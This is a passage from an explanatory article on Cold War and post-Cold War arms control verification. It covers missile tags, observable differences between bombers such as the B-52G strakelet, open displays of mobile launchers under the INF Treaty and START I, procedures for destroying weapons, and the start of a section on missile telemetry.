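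They thought an untagged weapon would be evidence that the owner had exceeded the limit, since their scheme would provide exactly one tag for each permitted weapon. Under START I, an unlisted missile was weaker evidence, because the parties numbered the missiles they had, which might be fewer than they were allowed. The owner could have left a missile off the list and still been within the limit. It could also have omitted one by accident, as the Americans did with their museum Poseidon.

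### How likely is one sighting?

Fetter and Garwin also estimated how quickly inspectors might find an illegal missile. They imagined 100 untagged missiles in a deployment area. Each inspection covers 1 percent of the area, and inspectors have a 20 percent chance of finding any given missile in the part they inspect. A given missile therefore escapes one inspection with probability 0.998, and all 100 escape with probability 0.998 to the power of 100, or about 82 percent. After eight inspections, four a year for two years, the chance that all 100 have escaped falls to about 20 percent. The result does not depend on the size of the legal force.

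The calculation assumes that the missiles are scattered independently. If the owner parked all 100 in one patch small enough for a single inspection to cover, eight random inspections would have only about an 8 percent chance of including that patch. START I also did not let inspectors roam through deployment areas in this way.

Fetter and Garwin saw another difficulty in the host's control over access. A government with an untagged missile in a shed would probably make excuses to delay or refuse an inspection. The other side could then complain of suspicious behaviour but would have no missile to show, and Fetter and Garwin worried that the world might come to accept only an untagged missile as proof. Satellites could help a little by watching what left the site just before the inspectors arrived.

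### Tags that the owner could not copy

A factory can put the same production number on two missiles, so American laboratories tried to develop marks that even the missiles' owner could not forge. *US START TID Development Program* (Fuller, 2006) dates this work to 1986–1992. Fuller, who managed the Department of Energy's part of it for the last two of those years, called it a quest for "extreme security".

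The leading design was the reflective-particle tag from Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory. *Tagging RDT&E* (Hill, Dreasei and McCann, 1994), a contractor's report for the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency, described how it worked. Someone applied a clear plastic containing flakes of hematite, a shiny iron mineral, directly to the missile or canister. The flakes set at random positions and angles. A reading device then lit the patch from 20 directions and recorded an image each time. At a later inspection, a computer compared new images with the originals and calculated how well they matched.

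To forge the tag, the owner would have had to reproduce the position and tilt of thousands of tiny flakes. Tolk wrote in *Reflective Particle Technology for Identification of Critical Components* that Sandia designed the tags to resist copying and transfer even after a very determined adversary had held them for years.

Several rival designs did less well in testing. One sent laser light through a bundle of glass fibres, but its connectors were so troublesome that testers could not establish whether each seal had a unique and repeatable pattern. Another used no tag and read the irregularities in the missile's own casing with ultrasound. It rarely confused one sample with another, but it too often failed to recognise a sample it had read before. A tag made of small diodes gave different readings as the temperature changed. Failures to recognise a genuine tag would have been a serious problem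 under a treaty, because each one would look like cheating, and after enough false alarms people might ignore real cheating.

The United States demonstrated the reflective-particle tag to the Soviet delegation in 1989, when it was not yet ready for production. Its first operational test was in November 1990, about eight months before the parties signed START I, and an improved version was tested in April 1992. The Defense Nuclear Agency put the ten prototype systems into storage, although Hill and colleagues considered them fit for field use after minor modifications. Sandia kept working on the design. *Non-Contact Handheld Reader for Reflective Particle Tags*, by Smartt, Sinclair and Sweatt, describes a later reader that does not have to touch the tag.

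The technology's late arrival probably made it less likely to be adopted. The Soviets may also have disliked Americans bringing their own materials and cameras to the surface of a missile. With production numbers, each side only had to let the other read something its own factory had applied.

| What the owner might do | Production number | Reflective-particle tag |
|---|---|---|
| Give two missiles the same identity | Easy, but risky if inspectors see both | Very hard, because a copy should not match the original images |
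| Move the mark to another missile | Easy | Hard to do without visible damage |
| Put a different missile in a marked canister | Possible | Possible, unless the canister also has a seal |
| Keep a missile where nobody looks | Possible | Possible |

Either kind of mark reveals something about the force. If the other side can follow one missile for years, it may learn how often the missile goes for repair, and so how ready the force is. Sequential production numbers could also show how many missiles a factory has made, which may be why the Soviets wanted to mask part of theirs. The START I parties kept identifier data from the public, and the U.S. State Department's *Annex 1 to Notification Protocol* lists notices of it as non-releasable.

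A missile's owner might also worry that a tag contained something else. An electronic tag could hide a beacon for an incoming warhead to home in on. Fetter and Garwin suggested supplying twice as many tags as necessary, so that the owner could pick half at random and take them apart. A patch of plastic and hematite transmits nothing, so it would have been easier to accept, but the owner would still have had to worry about what the camera used to read it could see.

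Both methods make a secret force more expensive to run, although neither reveals a missile at a secret site. An unlisted missile cannot safely pass through a declared factory gate or repair depot where someone may check its number. The owner would need separate places to build, store and maintain it, and crews who could keep it secret. Fetter and Garwin argued that a hidden force would have to be a sizeable fraction of the legal one to matter militarily, so these facilities would probably have to be large.

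## How were weapons made distinguishable from space?

A satellite can photograph the shape of a silo or an aircraft, but it cannot read the serial number on a missile. Shape alone often did not show what a silo held or which limits applied to an aircraft. The Soviet Union had built tankers on the airframe of one of its heavy bombers, and SALT II limited only the bombers. The United States planned to put long-range cruise missiles on only some of its B-52s, and those aircraft then came under an extra limit. In two Soviet missile fields, silos of a single design held two kinds of missile.

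Negotiators had three ways of handling weapons that looked alike. They could apply a type rule, as they did for MIRVed missiles, and count every weapon of a type as having the greatest capability of that type. They could require a functionally related observable difference (FROD), a visible feature that shows whether an aircraft can do a particular job. Or they could require an externally observable difference, a visible feature that distinguishes two variants but doesn't itself determine what either can do.

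Under SALT II's type rule, an aircraft of a bomber type counted as a bomber unless its owner made it visibly different from those that could bomb. The Soviets, for example, had to make a tanker look unable to bomb if they did not want it counted. This made the side that could change the aircraft responsible for showing the difference.

### What made a difference functional

SALT II defined FRODs as "differences in the observable features of airplanes which indicate whether or not these airplanes" could perform a given mission. The three missions were serving as a heavy bomber, launching cruise missiles with a range of more than 600 kilometres, and launching ballistic missiles from the air. The differences had to be "verifiable by national technical means", and the airplanes' owner could take cooperative measures to aid verification.

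A distinguishing feature therefore had to be visible to satellites and affect whether the aircraft could drop bombs. Grey paint would not qualify because it has no effect on bombing, and missing bomb-release wiring would not qualify because satellites can't see it. A tanker with a large fuel tank bulging out of its former bomb bay would meet both requirements if the bulge showed up in photographs.

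The negotiators did not list acceptable features, and they wrote the definition only for aircraft. They applied it to some awkward Soviet cases.

| Aircraft | Lookalike | What SALT II required |
|---|---|---|
| Tu-142 submarine hunter | Tu-95 bomber ("Bear") | Nothing, while it kept its 1979 configuration |
| 31 Myasishchev tankers | Myasishchev bomber ("Bison") | A functional difference within six months of the treaty's entry into force |
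| Any other aircraft of a heavy bomber type | Heavy bomber | A functional difference, or it counted as a bomber |
| B-52, B-1, Bear or Bison without long-range cruise missiles | Same type with them | An external difference, or it counted as a cruise missile carrier |
| Aircraft of a newer type without long-range cruise missiles | Same type with them | A functional difference, or it counted as a cruise missile carrier |

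The parties exempted the Tu-142 by declaring it a separate type, and they added that this set no precedent, so the Soviets could not cite it to argue for excluding another Bear variant. The Soviets could improve the Tu-142 for hunting submarines. A Bear equipped for reconnaissance had no such exemption and would have counted as a bomber unless it had a functional difference.

The 31 tankers mattered because the Soviet bomber force was small. If the declared total of 156 heavy bombers excluded them, counting them would have raised it by a fifth. The Soviets promised that, within six months of the treaty's entry into force, they would give the tankers features showing that they could not do a bomber's job, but the treaty never entered into force.

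### The fairing on the B-52G

A B-52 with long-range cruise missiles counted against both the overall ceiling and a limit of 1,320 that also covered launchers for MIRVed missiles. In June 1979 the United States had 1,046 of those launchers and 573 heavy bombers, nearly all of them B-52s. Under a type rule without exceptions, putting cruise missiles on one B-52 would have made all of them count toward the 1,320 limit, bringing the total to about 1,600, nearly 300 over.

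For bomber types that already existed, the negotiators accepted an external difference as enough, probably because they had little choice. A B-52 becomes a cruise missile carrier mainly through new electronics and a pylon under each wing that holds six missiles. The pylons are functional and easy to see, but ground crews can remove them, and the Air Force planned to store them with the missiles already attached. A carrier parked without its pylons would have looked like any other B-52G.

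Boeing therefore gave the B-52Gs it converted a "strakelet", a rounded fairing that smoothed the join between the wing and the fuselage and changed the aircraft's outline from above. Estimates from 1980 put the cost at half a million dollars per aircraft, out of $11.5 million for the whole conversion. The cost was low partly because the aircraft was already in the workshop for other changes.

The marker also let the Air Force convert only part of the fleet. In October 1981, it cut the number of B-52Gs it would convert from 172 to 105, according to *Opportunities to Reduce the Cost of Some B-52 Modifications* (1982), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors. Without a visible difference, the other 67 aircraft would still have counted as cruise missile carriers, even though they could not launch the missiles.

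The budget listed the strakelet as a functionally related observable difference (FROD), but it did not meet the treaty's definition, because the strakelet is a fairing and plays no part in launching missiles. The Air Force could have left it off a B-52G equipped for cruise missiles, and the aircraft would have carried them just as well. A country can omit a marker like this and keep the capability, but it can remove a functional difference only by giving the capability up.

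Analysts could still have caught this kind of cheating in other ways. Under SALT II, a bomber counted as a carrier once it left the shop that converted it, so analysts could watch the shop and compare the aircraft that went in with those that came out with strakelets. A clear photograph of a B-52G with missile pylons but no strakelets would also have been hard to explain. But in both cases the evidence would have come from watching the conversion or the missiles, and the strakelet would have been only the owner's statement, which analysts could check against that evidence.

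The United States openly exceeded the SALT II limit. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Breaks SALT II Limit, Deploys 131st Nuclear B-52* reported in November 1986 that the Pentagon had announced the flight of a newly modified bomber from Kelly Air Force Base to Carswell, both in Texas. If the 131st such bomber broke the limit of 1,320, which also counted launchers for MIRVed missiles, the United States must have had 1,190 of those launchers at the time.

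The stricter rule for newer types might have mattered if the Air Force had chosen another aircraft. In 1978 it paid for studies of wide-bodied transports as missile carriers, including the Boeing 747, which could have held between 48 and 90 missiles. If it had built a bomber version, other military 747s might have needed a functional difference to avoid being counted, and a fairing would not have been enough. The idea was abandoned in August 1979 for military and political reasons.

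### Marking missiles and silos

The parties also used external differences to distinguish cruise missiles, and these differences were even closer to labels. If the owner had flown a missile more than 600 kilometres, SALT II counted every missile of that type as long-range. A shorter-range missile was exempt from the limits if its visible design distinguished it from the long-range types. Unarmed drones also had to look different from cruise missiles.

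Observers cannot reliably determine a cruise missile's range or warhead from its exterior, or even from its test flights. The treaty measured range as the distance the missile could fly before running out of fuel, and an owner can always end a test early. A different fin or nose would have let an analyst identify a missile's type, but not verify that the type was classified correctly.

For missile silos and submarines, SALT II required visible differences only in future work. The external design of any launcher built or converted after the treaty entered into force had to show whether it was for MIRVed missiles. Submarines with MIRVed missiles also had to look different from those without. Programmes already under way when the parties signed were exempt. Surface features can be changed cheaply while a silo is still being designed, but adding them to hundreds of finished silos means sending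 crews to every one. The exemption meant that the silos causing arguments in 1979 could stay as they were.

### The fields at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk

The worst of those arguments concerned two missile fields in Ukraine, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk. Fred Iklé described the problem to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger in the autumn of 1976, in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*. The fields had a total of 180 launchers, all of the type that the Americans associated with the SS-19, a missile the Soviets had tested with up to six warheads. Intelligence indicated that some silos held SS-19s and others held the older SS-11, but there was "no hard evidence on the mix".

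Soviet negotiators had just agreed in Geneva to count all launchers for the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 as MIRVed, except at these two fields, which they wanted to treat as a special case. They said that more of the 180 silos held missiles without MIRVs than with them. Iklé was still pleased, because the Soviets had confined the problem to two fields. If the Soviets could have put SS-11s in SS-19 silos anywhere in the country, the Americans would have had to take their word for the number of MIRVed missiles.

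President Carter wanted the exception removed. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, responded at the White House in September 1977, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. He called the American doubts "artificially contrived" and said that launchers for MIRVed missiles had distinctive, unconcealed features that American satellites could see perfectly well. But to finish the treaty, he said, the Soviet Union would count every launcher in both fields toward the limit of 820 on launchers for MIRVed ICBMs.

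He may have been right about the features. The Americans still did not know the mix after photographing the fields, but they also had an interest in insisting on the higher count. Under the type rule, the two sides did not have to settle who was right.

If more than half of the silos held missiles without MIRVs, the Soviets gave up at least 91 of the 820 launchers they were allowed for MIRVed ICBMs, or about 11 percent. Gromyko called the decision "quite painful" and tied it to Carter's assurance that the Soviets could put MIRVs on as many of their heavy missiles as they liked within the 820. Heavy missiles still had their own limit of 308. The Soviets declared only 608 launchers for MIRVed ICBMs in June 1979, so the concession reduced the number they could add later but did not force them to remove any immediately.

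The Americans could now check the two fields by counting silos, without knowing which missile each silo held. The count would not change if a crew swapped an SS-11 for an SS-19 on a cloudy night.

A type rule also has the drawback of giving an owner a reason to upgrade weaker weapons to the level at which they already count. Once a silo counted as MIRVed, the Soviets could replace its SS-11 with a six-warhead SS-19 without changing the declared total, so they gained nothing under the treaty by keeping the older missile.

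### What a flight test could miss

A type rule also depends on detecting a weapon's greatest capability, which for missiles meant watching flight tests. At the same meeting, Carter said it was impossible to be sure whether a new missile in a test had MIRVs. This surprised Gromyko, who had understood that both sides could tell, and he questioned whether the United States lacked the technology to do so.

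Carter worried that a country could test a new missile with one warhead and then fit it with MIRVs already proven on another missile. Observers would have seen only single-warhead flights, so the missile would have been classified under the type rule as a single-warhead missile. Carter wanted to stop tests of all new ICBMs, with a few named exceptions. Gromyko offered to stop only tests of new MIRVed ICBMs, which would have left this loophole open.

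The final treaty allowed each side to test and deploy one new type of light ICBM. It also made it harder to test a missile below its real capability. Observers were to count each manoeuvre a missile made for aiming and releasing warheads, even if no warhead came off, and the total could not exceed the maximum number of warheads for that type. If an existing type of ICBM flew with a single warhead and a device for aiming it, the warhead had to weigh at least half the missile's throw-weight. That left little room to add more warheads later without a noticeable change.

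Countries had sometimes tested a weapon with much greater capability than they used. SALT II listed the American Minuteman III as tested with seven warheads, although the United States had never deployed it with more than three. This did not count against any American limit, because the treaty did not count warheads. The United States promised not to test or deploy the missile with more than three while the treaty lasted.

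### What "distinguishable" meant in START I

By 1991 the two sides had accepted inspections, so they no longer needed every difference to be visible from orbit. The U.S. State Department's *Terms and Their Definitions*, an annex to START I, defined "distinguishable" as "different on the basis of the totality of functional and external differences" that satellites could observe. If a party thought its satellite observations might be inconclusive, differences that inspectors could see were enough.

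An American commentary on the annex, the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions*, explains that there always had to be a functional difference. If it was inside the weapon, the owner also had to provide an external one. Inspectors had to be able to see the external difference, but the owner did not have to make it large enough for satellites to see or park the aircraft where satellites could photograph it. A separate article of the treaty covered open displays.

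The strakelet would have suited this arrangement better than it had suited SALT II. Satellites could have looked for the strakelet, while inspectors examined the launch equipment whose presence it indicated. Each side chose the distinguishing features for its own weapons. These features had to be meaningful, and the other side could complain to the treaty's commission if it found them inadequate.

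START I sorted heavy bombers into five categories: those with long-range nuclear cruise missiles, those with other nuclear weapons, those with only conventional weapons, test aircraft and training aircraft. Most American cruise missile carriers counted as ten warheads each, a bomber with other nuclear weapons counted as one, and a bomber with only conventional weapons counted as none. The treaty classed tankers, reconnaissance aircraft and jamming aircraft built on bomber airframes as "former heavy bombers", which provided a lasting solution to the problem of the Soviet tankers.

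The parties also adopted a rule for large aircraft that satellites could help apply. Any bomber with an "integrated planform area" of more than 310 square metres, roughly the size of its outline from above, counted as a heavy bomber even if its owner had not declared it as one. The owner could exclude it only by satisfying the other side that it could not fly more than 8,000 kilometres and did not have long-range nuclear cruise missiles. The negotiators based the rule on area because an analyst can measure an outline in a photograph much more easily than an aircraft's range.

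At distinguishability exhibitions, each party showed inspectors examples of its bombers and cruise missiles and pointed out the features that distinguished one category or variant from another. The parties began showing each other weapons before START I entered into force. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they signed an agreement on early exhibitions the same day as the treaty, allowing each side to confirm the technical characteristics that the other had declared. An analyst with a close-up photograph and measurements of a feature would be much more likely to recognise it in a blurred satellite image.

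A bomber's location also indicated which category it should belong to, because the parties listed their air bases by the category of bomber each one housed. If a satellite photographed an aircraft with the features of a cruise missile carrier at a base for conventional bombers, the aircraft was either visiting or in the wrong place. Former heavy bombers could share a base with heavy bombers, so analysts still had to tell the aircraft apart at those bases.

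A bomber's base was probably a more useful clue for satellite monitoring than many of the features on the aircraft. A base is kilometres across, so analysts can identify it even in an image too poor to show a small fairing. But a bomber can change bases in a few hours, so the clue was reliable only for aircraft that stayed at their bases.

### Converted bombers and submarine tubes under New START

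The two governments wanted New START to be simpler than START I. Before drafting it, they agreed to adapt START I's verification measures and make them less costly, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2016). They also changed the counting rules. Under START I, every tube on a missile submarine counted as holding a missile from the submarine's launch until the tube was eliminated, even if the submarine had been converted for other purposes and could no longer carry ballistic missiles. Under New START, a launcher counted as deployed only if it actually held a missile, according to *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers*, an American explanation of the new rules.

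This gave a more accurate picture of the forces and let the owner get credit for smaller changes. It also required the other side to verify those changes, some of which were invisible from space.

To meet the New START limits by February 2018, the United States disabled four of the 24 launch tubes on each of its 14 Trident submarines, 56 tubes in all, and converted 41 B-52H bombers to carry only conventional weapons. It then stopped counting any of the 97 toward the limits. The submarines stayed in service with their other tubes, and the bombers kept flying. Most of the work on the bombers was inside the aircraft, where technicians removed equipment needed to use nuclear weapons.

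Russia objected that it could not confirm that the tubes could no longer launch missiles or that the bombers could no longer use nuclear weapons, as the treaty required. It suspected that the United States could reverse the conversions. The United States replied that it had followed the treaty's conversion rules and was within the limits. The treaty allowed 800 launchers and bombers, and the United States declared exactly 800. Counting the 97 converted launchers and bombers would have raised its total to 897.

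Russian inspectors could look at a converted tube or cockpit, so they were not relying on satellites alone. But they could not tell from seeing that equipment had been removed how long it would take to put back. The United States wanted to keep using the aircraft and submarines, so it did not settle the question by cutting up the bombers or filling the tubes with concrete. The more useful a converted weapon remains, the harder it is to convince others that the conversion is permanent.

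Visible differences are a poor answer to this problem. The Russians already knew how many converted B-52Hs there were, but they doubted what the aircraft could do. The Air Force could have added a fairing so that satellites could count them, but that would not have settled the doubt. The doubt would be worse if the change were only in software, because a technician could reverse it without removing a panel. The same difficulty arises with two data centres that have identical buildings but computers doing different work.

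American and Russian inspections stopped in 2020, and Russia was still making the complaint when it suspended its participation in New START in February 2023. The two sides had not resolved the complaint when the treaty expired in February 2026.

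## How did open displays on request work?

Satellites can't detect visible differences between weapons that are indoors. Soviet mobile launchers could stay in garages and bombers in hangars, so the INF Treaty and START I let one side ask the other to leave such weapons outside long enough for satellites to photograph them.

For these displays, crews opened the roofs of garages that held truck-mounted missile launchers, so that satellites could photograph the inside. Missile silos did not need such displays, because analysts could count them in satellite images even with their doors shut. Crews opened a silo's door for inspectors who had come to count warheads, or as the first step in destroying the silo.

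### Looking for SS-20s in SS-25 garages

The INF Treaty banned the SS-20, a truck-mounted Soviet missile with three warheads. It did not ban the SS-25, a truck-mounted ICBM that came from the same factory and had a similar-looking first stage. American inspectors could visit the SS-20 bases but not most SS-25 bases, so the Soviets might have kept some SS-20s in SS-25 garages. The White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988), which asked the Senate to approve the treaty, said that opening the garage roofs would help American satellites check for this.

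The United States could make six requests per calendar year, each for one base. The Soviets then had six hours to open the roofs of all the launcher garages at the base and move every launcher, with its missile, completely outside. Everything had to stay in the open until twelve hours after the request. The rule did not cover SS-25 bases on former SS-20 sites, because inspectors could visit those.

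The treaty gave both sides this right, but only the Soviet Union had mobile ICBMs to display. The right lasted for three years or until START entered into force, whichever came first, so it expired in 1991, more than three years before START I took effect. By the time it expired, the Soviets were supposed to have destroyed all their SS-20s, but the Americans could no longer request a display to check whether any were left in SS-25 garages.

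### Making a request under START I

Article XII of the *Treaty on the Reduction and Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* extended open displays to missile trains and bombers. Each side could make seven requests a year, each covering only one kind of weapon. Neither side could request a display at the same road-mobile missile base, train parking site or air base more than twice a year.

| Rule | INF | START I, road-mobile launchers |
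|---|---|---|
| Requests per year | 6 | 7, shared with trains and bombers |
| Display begins | Within 6 hours of the request | Within 12 hours of the request |
| Display ends | 12 hours after the request | 18 hours after the request |
| Guaranteed viewing time | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| Launchers shown | All at one base | Those in chosen parts of one base, up to 10 percent of the force |
| Position of launchers | Completely outside | Beside the garage or halfway out |

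If the United States wanted to see some Russian SS-25s, it named one or more of the restricted areas where they were based. Russia then had twelve hours to open the garage roofs there and move the launchers at least halfway out. The launchers had to stay outside, uncovered, until eighteen hours after the request, which gave satellites at least six hours to observe them.

The Americans' ability to choose when to ask mattered because a photographic satellite in low orbit passes over a base only at certain times, and its cameras need daylight. If the best pass was at 11 a.m. local time, the Americans had to send the request between 5 and 11 p.m. the day before. Yoshkar-Ola, one of the SS-25 bases, gets only about seven hours of daylight in late December, so a badly timed request could have put most of the display in the dark.

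Russia could track American satellites and predict when they would pass, but this was little help when the launchers had to stay outside for six hours. Cloud was a bigger problem for the Americans, who had to choose a day at least twelve hours ahead. If one side cancelled a display because of circumstances beyond its control (force majeure), the other got its request back. But a display that went ahead still counted as one of the seven, even if cloud hid the launchers from the cameras. Radar works through cloud, but its images might not have been sharp enough to identify the launchers.

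### What could analysts learn from the count?

A photograph of nine launchers would be little use for checking their number if a tenth could be hidden in a nearby shed. START I made hiding one harder by limiting each restricted area to five square kilometres, a square about 2.2 kilometres on each side, which is small enough for analysts to search thoroughly. It also required all the deployed missiles in an area to be of a single type.

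The limit on garage space also helped. If Russia declared nine launchers and had nine single garages, a display would show nine open roofs and up to nine launchers, with no spare garage for a tenth. Training launchers also had to be distinguishable from real ones by satellite, so analysts could tell which vehicles to count.

If analysts counted ten launchers where Russia had declared nine, they would have good evidence of a violation. A count of eight would be harder to interpret, because Russia had to display only the launchers in the restricted area at the time, and some could be away on routine movements in the surrounding deployment area.

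Even a count of nine did not rule out cheating. A declared launcher might be out in the forest while an undeclared one took its place in the garage. The display would then show the expected number, even though Russia had one launcher too many. To discover this, the Americans would need to find the launcher in the forest at about the same time, or use serial numbers to identify the missiles.

Russia could also have used the twelve hours to move an extra launcher out of sight. A circular deployment area of the maximum size would have a radius of about 200 kilometres, so a truck averaging 20 kilometres an hour could drive from the centre to the edge in ten hours. Under INF, the Soviets had only six hours, enough for the same truck to travel 120 kilometres.

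Moving the extra launcher would have carried some risk. The Americans knew when they would send the request, so they could plan to photograph the base and the nearby roads before and after. A launcher leaving just after the request would have been suspicious, although Russia could have called it a routine movement.

The longer notice was probably acceptable because inspectors could now visit these bases too. A side that had chosen a facility for inspection could not request a display there until the inspectors left, nor could it choose a facility for inspection until any display it had requested there was over.

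The Americans could still request a display at one base while their inspectors were at another. Article XII also dropped the INF rule that only one base could be on display at a time. Requesting several displays at once could have made it harder for Russia to hide surplus launchers by moving them between bases.

### How much of the force could a side see?

Each request could cover restricted areas at only one base, with no more than 10 percent of the country's deployed road-mobile launchers. Even if the requesting side used all seven requests on these launchers and none on trains or bombers, it could therefore cover at most 70 percent of them in a year. It would also have needed to spread the requests over at least four bases, because it could make only two per base.

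The actual share could easily be lower, because a request covered whole restricted areas. Suppose a country had 324 launchers in 36 restricted areas, with nine in each. Ten percent would be 32 launchers, so a request could cover only three areas, with 27 launchers, because a fourth would bring the total to 36. Seven requests would cover 21 areas with 189 launchers, or about 58 percent of the force.

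The limit was probably meant to protect the launchers, since the other side knew exactly where some of them were for at least six hours during a display. Under the 10 percent rule, at least nine-tenths of the force could stay hidden during a single request.

If a country kept an extra launcher in one of those 36 areas, and the other side chose areas at random without repeats, there would be a 58 percent chance that a display covered that area during the year. The chance of catching the country would be lower, because it might move the launcher in time or pass it off as a declared one. But it would have to be ready to do this at any of its bases, on any day of the year.

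These figures hold only if the requesting side used all seven requests. The treaty set a maximum but did not require either side to request any displays, so the quotas do not indicate how many took place or what the photographs showed.

### Trains and bombers

Missile trains came under similar rules. A country could have up to seven rail garrisons, each with no more than five parking sites. A garrison could not have more parking sites or train sheds than the number of trains declared there. The trains had to use a standard arrangement of cars, so analysts could compare what they saw with the declared arrangement.

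A request could cover up to eight parking sites, with no more than two in any garrison. Crews had to pull each train completely out of its shed but could keep it within the garrison. In December 1991 the parties agreed to list a designation for each parking site in the data base, according to the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty JCIC Joint Statements*. The requesting side had to use these designations, which left less room for argument about which train it meant.

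An empty parking site proved nothing, because up to half of a country's deployed rail-mobile launchers could be away on routine movements at once, and others might be moving to a new base.

For bombers, a request covered all the heavy bombers and former heavy bombers at one air base. Crews had to move each aircraft completely out of its hangar, unless maintenance or operations made it hard to move. Within twelve hours of the request, the owner had to identify any aircraft that fell under this exception. The exception was reasonable, because a bomber under repair may be impossible to tow, but it also gave the owner an excuse to keep an aircraft inside. An inspection would have checked that excuse better than another satellite photograph.

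The U.S. Air Force manual for treaty reporting lists separate notices for bombers that could not be moved and for displays cancelled because of force majeure. It marks the section on cooperative measures as not applicable to American ICBMs, which were in silos. The United States therefore had only bombers to display, while Russia also had missiles on trucks and trains. Each side could make seven requests, but the United States had to divide its requests among three kinds of weapon.

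### Exercises and crises

A country could have used a military exercise to move weapons with little scrutiny, so START I limited exercises and let the other side check afterwards. Each country could hold one major strategic exercise with bombers a year, lasting no more than 30 days. During the exercise, the other side could not inspect the air bases involved. But within 30 days of receiving notice that the exercise was over, it could request a display at one of those bases without the request counting towards its seven.

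Mobile missiles also left their restricted areas or rail garrisons and spread out for exercises, which could last up to 30 days. A country could hold no more than two in any two calendar years. During an exercise, the other side could not request displays at the bases involved. It did not get an extra display afterwards, but it could send inspectors to count the launchers at a base and add those that had not returned. This was a better check than a display alone because it accounted for missing launchers.

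The treaty also allowed "operational dispersals", when a country moved its forces out for reasons other than an exercise, such as a crisis. It did not limit the number of dispersals, their length or the number of weapons involved. During a dispersal, the country could suspend inspections, displays and nearly all of its notifications, but still had to give notice of missile test flights.

Once the country announced the dispersal was over, the other side had to wait four days to request displays again. It then had two extra requests, which it had to use within 30 days of the end of the dispersal. If it used both on road-mobile launchers, it could see at most 20 percent of them. That was a small share after a dispersal that might have lasted months, although normal inspections and the seven annual requests also resumed.

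The parties could hardly have agreed to stricter terms, because a government that feared an attack would not have parked its missiles in the open at its opponent's request. But the terms also let either side stop displaying its forces just when the other was most worried about them.

### Destroying weapons in view of satellites

Satellites could also check a country's claim that it had destroyed weapons. *START I*, an American legal analysis of the treaty, explains that the parties included no right to inspect the destruction of a silo because satellites could monitor it.

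The owner had to give 30 days' notice before starting the demolition. It then moved any missiles, missile containers and support equipment at least 1,000 metres away, so that analysts would not confuse the demolition with ordinary work on the missiles. Once crews opened or removed the silo door, they had 180 days to destroy the door and the structure around the top of the silo, and to either excavate the silo to a depth of at least eight metres or blast it to at least six.

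The hole then had to stay visible for 90 days. Crews could smooth its sides for safety but could not fill it with earth until the 90 days were over. A satellite would probably get a clear photograph in that time, even in a cloudy region. The silo stopped counting toward the limits as soon as the required digging or blasting was complete, so the owner had no reason to want the photographs taken sooner.

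| Item | What crews had to do | How long it had to stay visible |
|---|---|---|
| Missile silo | Excavate to 8 metres or blast to 6 | During the work and for 90 days afterwards |
| Garage for mobile launchers | Demolish it and destroy the foundation | The destroyed foundation, for 90 days or until an inspection |
| Heavy bomber | Cut off the tail, separate the wings and cut the fuselage in two | During the work, then for 90 days or until an inspection |
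| Submarine, if crews cut out its missile tubes | Remove the tubes and the parts of the hull around them | During the work and for 10 days after notice of completion |

Inspectors and satellites each verified part of a bomber's destruction. If the owner said it was destroying a bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles, inspectors could come at the start to confirm that it was not a bomber that counted as fewer warheads. They did not stay for the rest of the destruction because it could take up to 60 days and satellites could observe the airframe being cut up.

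The owner had to cut the tail and fuselage at places that were obviously not assembly joints, because parts separated at a joint could be put back together. The tail had to come off first, and the aircraft stopped counting toward the limits once it was removed. The American B-2 bomber has no tail section, so the parties agreed not to eliminate any B-2 under the treaty until their commission had worked out another method.

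The submarine rule had a similar purpose. The extra ten days gave the other side time to confirm by satellite that the owner had not kept the ribs of the missile compartment or started rebuilding it. If the owner later used the submarine for another purpose, it had to differ from a missile submarine in ways that satellites could observe.

A country did not have to destroy the missile that had been in a silo, so the 90-day photographs confirmed only that the country had one fewer launcher.

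### The SS-23 trucks that were welded back together

The Soviets found a weakness in these methods under the INF Treaty, which required them to destroy the launchers for their SS-23, a shorter-range missile. After completing the required procedures, they welded sections back onto some of the vehicles, according to the legal analysis *START I*.

The Soviets wanted to reuse military equipment in the civilian economy, where a heavy truck is useful without a missile. A repaired truck could not necessarily launch missiles again, but from above it could look much more like a launcher than a truck with a piece missing. Analysts who had counted it as destroyed might then have to find out whether it was a working launcher.

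START I still allowed the owner to keep the truck, but crews now had to destroy the mechanism that raised and launched the missile, along with the supports that kept the truck level. They also had to shorten the chassis by at least 0.78 metres, and nobody was allowed to reattach the pieces they cut off. The rules were stricter for missile-train railcars, which crews had to cut in half.

Compliance with the rule about trucks would have been hard to verify by satellite alone. If public estimates of camera resolution from 1979 were right, the piece missing from a truck would be only about three to five times as long as the smallest detail the best cameras could distinguish. START I therefore required crews to destroy mobile launchers at declared sites, where inspectors watched the work. A destroyed silo, by contrast, left a hole several metres deep, and rebuilding it would have required conspicuous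 construction.

### New START

New START seems to have dropped displays on request. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, an American commentary, lists ten parts of the treaty's protocol, on subjects such as notifications, inspections and the destruction of weapons. None of the ten is devoted to open displays. The two governments may have thought inspections and serial numbers made the displays unnecessary.

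The two sides continued to help each other's satellite monitoring in other ways. Each had to give 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuel missile left the factory, which the commentary says helped the other side follow missile movements by satellite. An analyst with that notice knew when to watch the factory and what should leave it, but could no longer ask the other side to open a garage at the missile's destination.

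## What did telemetry reveal, and why share it?

Observers can use satellite photographs to count launchers displayed in the open, but the photographs don't show how much a missile can lift or how many warheads it can release. Observers learn this from flight tests, and much of the evidence is in the telemetry.

Engineers collect missile test data by radio because a test missile does not come back in one piece. Instruments on board measure quantities such as engine pressure, fuel flow and acceleration. A transmitter sends the readings down as a stream of numbers, and the testing country's ground stations record them. Anyone with a sensitive enough receiver in the right place can record them too.

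### Weighing a missile by radio

A missile's acceleration depends on how hard its engine pushes and how heavy it is, so an analyst who knows the push and the acceleration can work out the weight. Suppose a missile's last large stage is about to burn out. Its thrust is 400 kilonewtons, and an accelerometer on board reads 40 metres per second squared. (The accelerometer does not register gravity, which pulls equally on the instrument and the missile.) Dividing thrust by acceleration gives the mass:

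400,000 ÷ 40 = 10,000 kilograms, or 10 tonnes.

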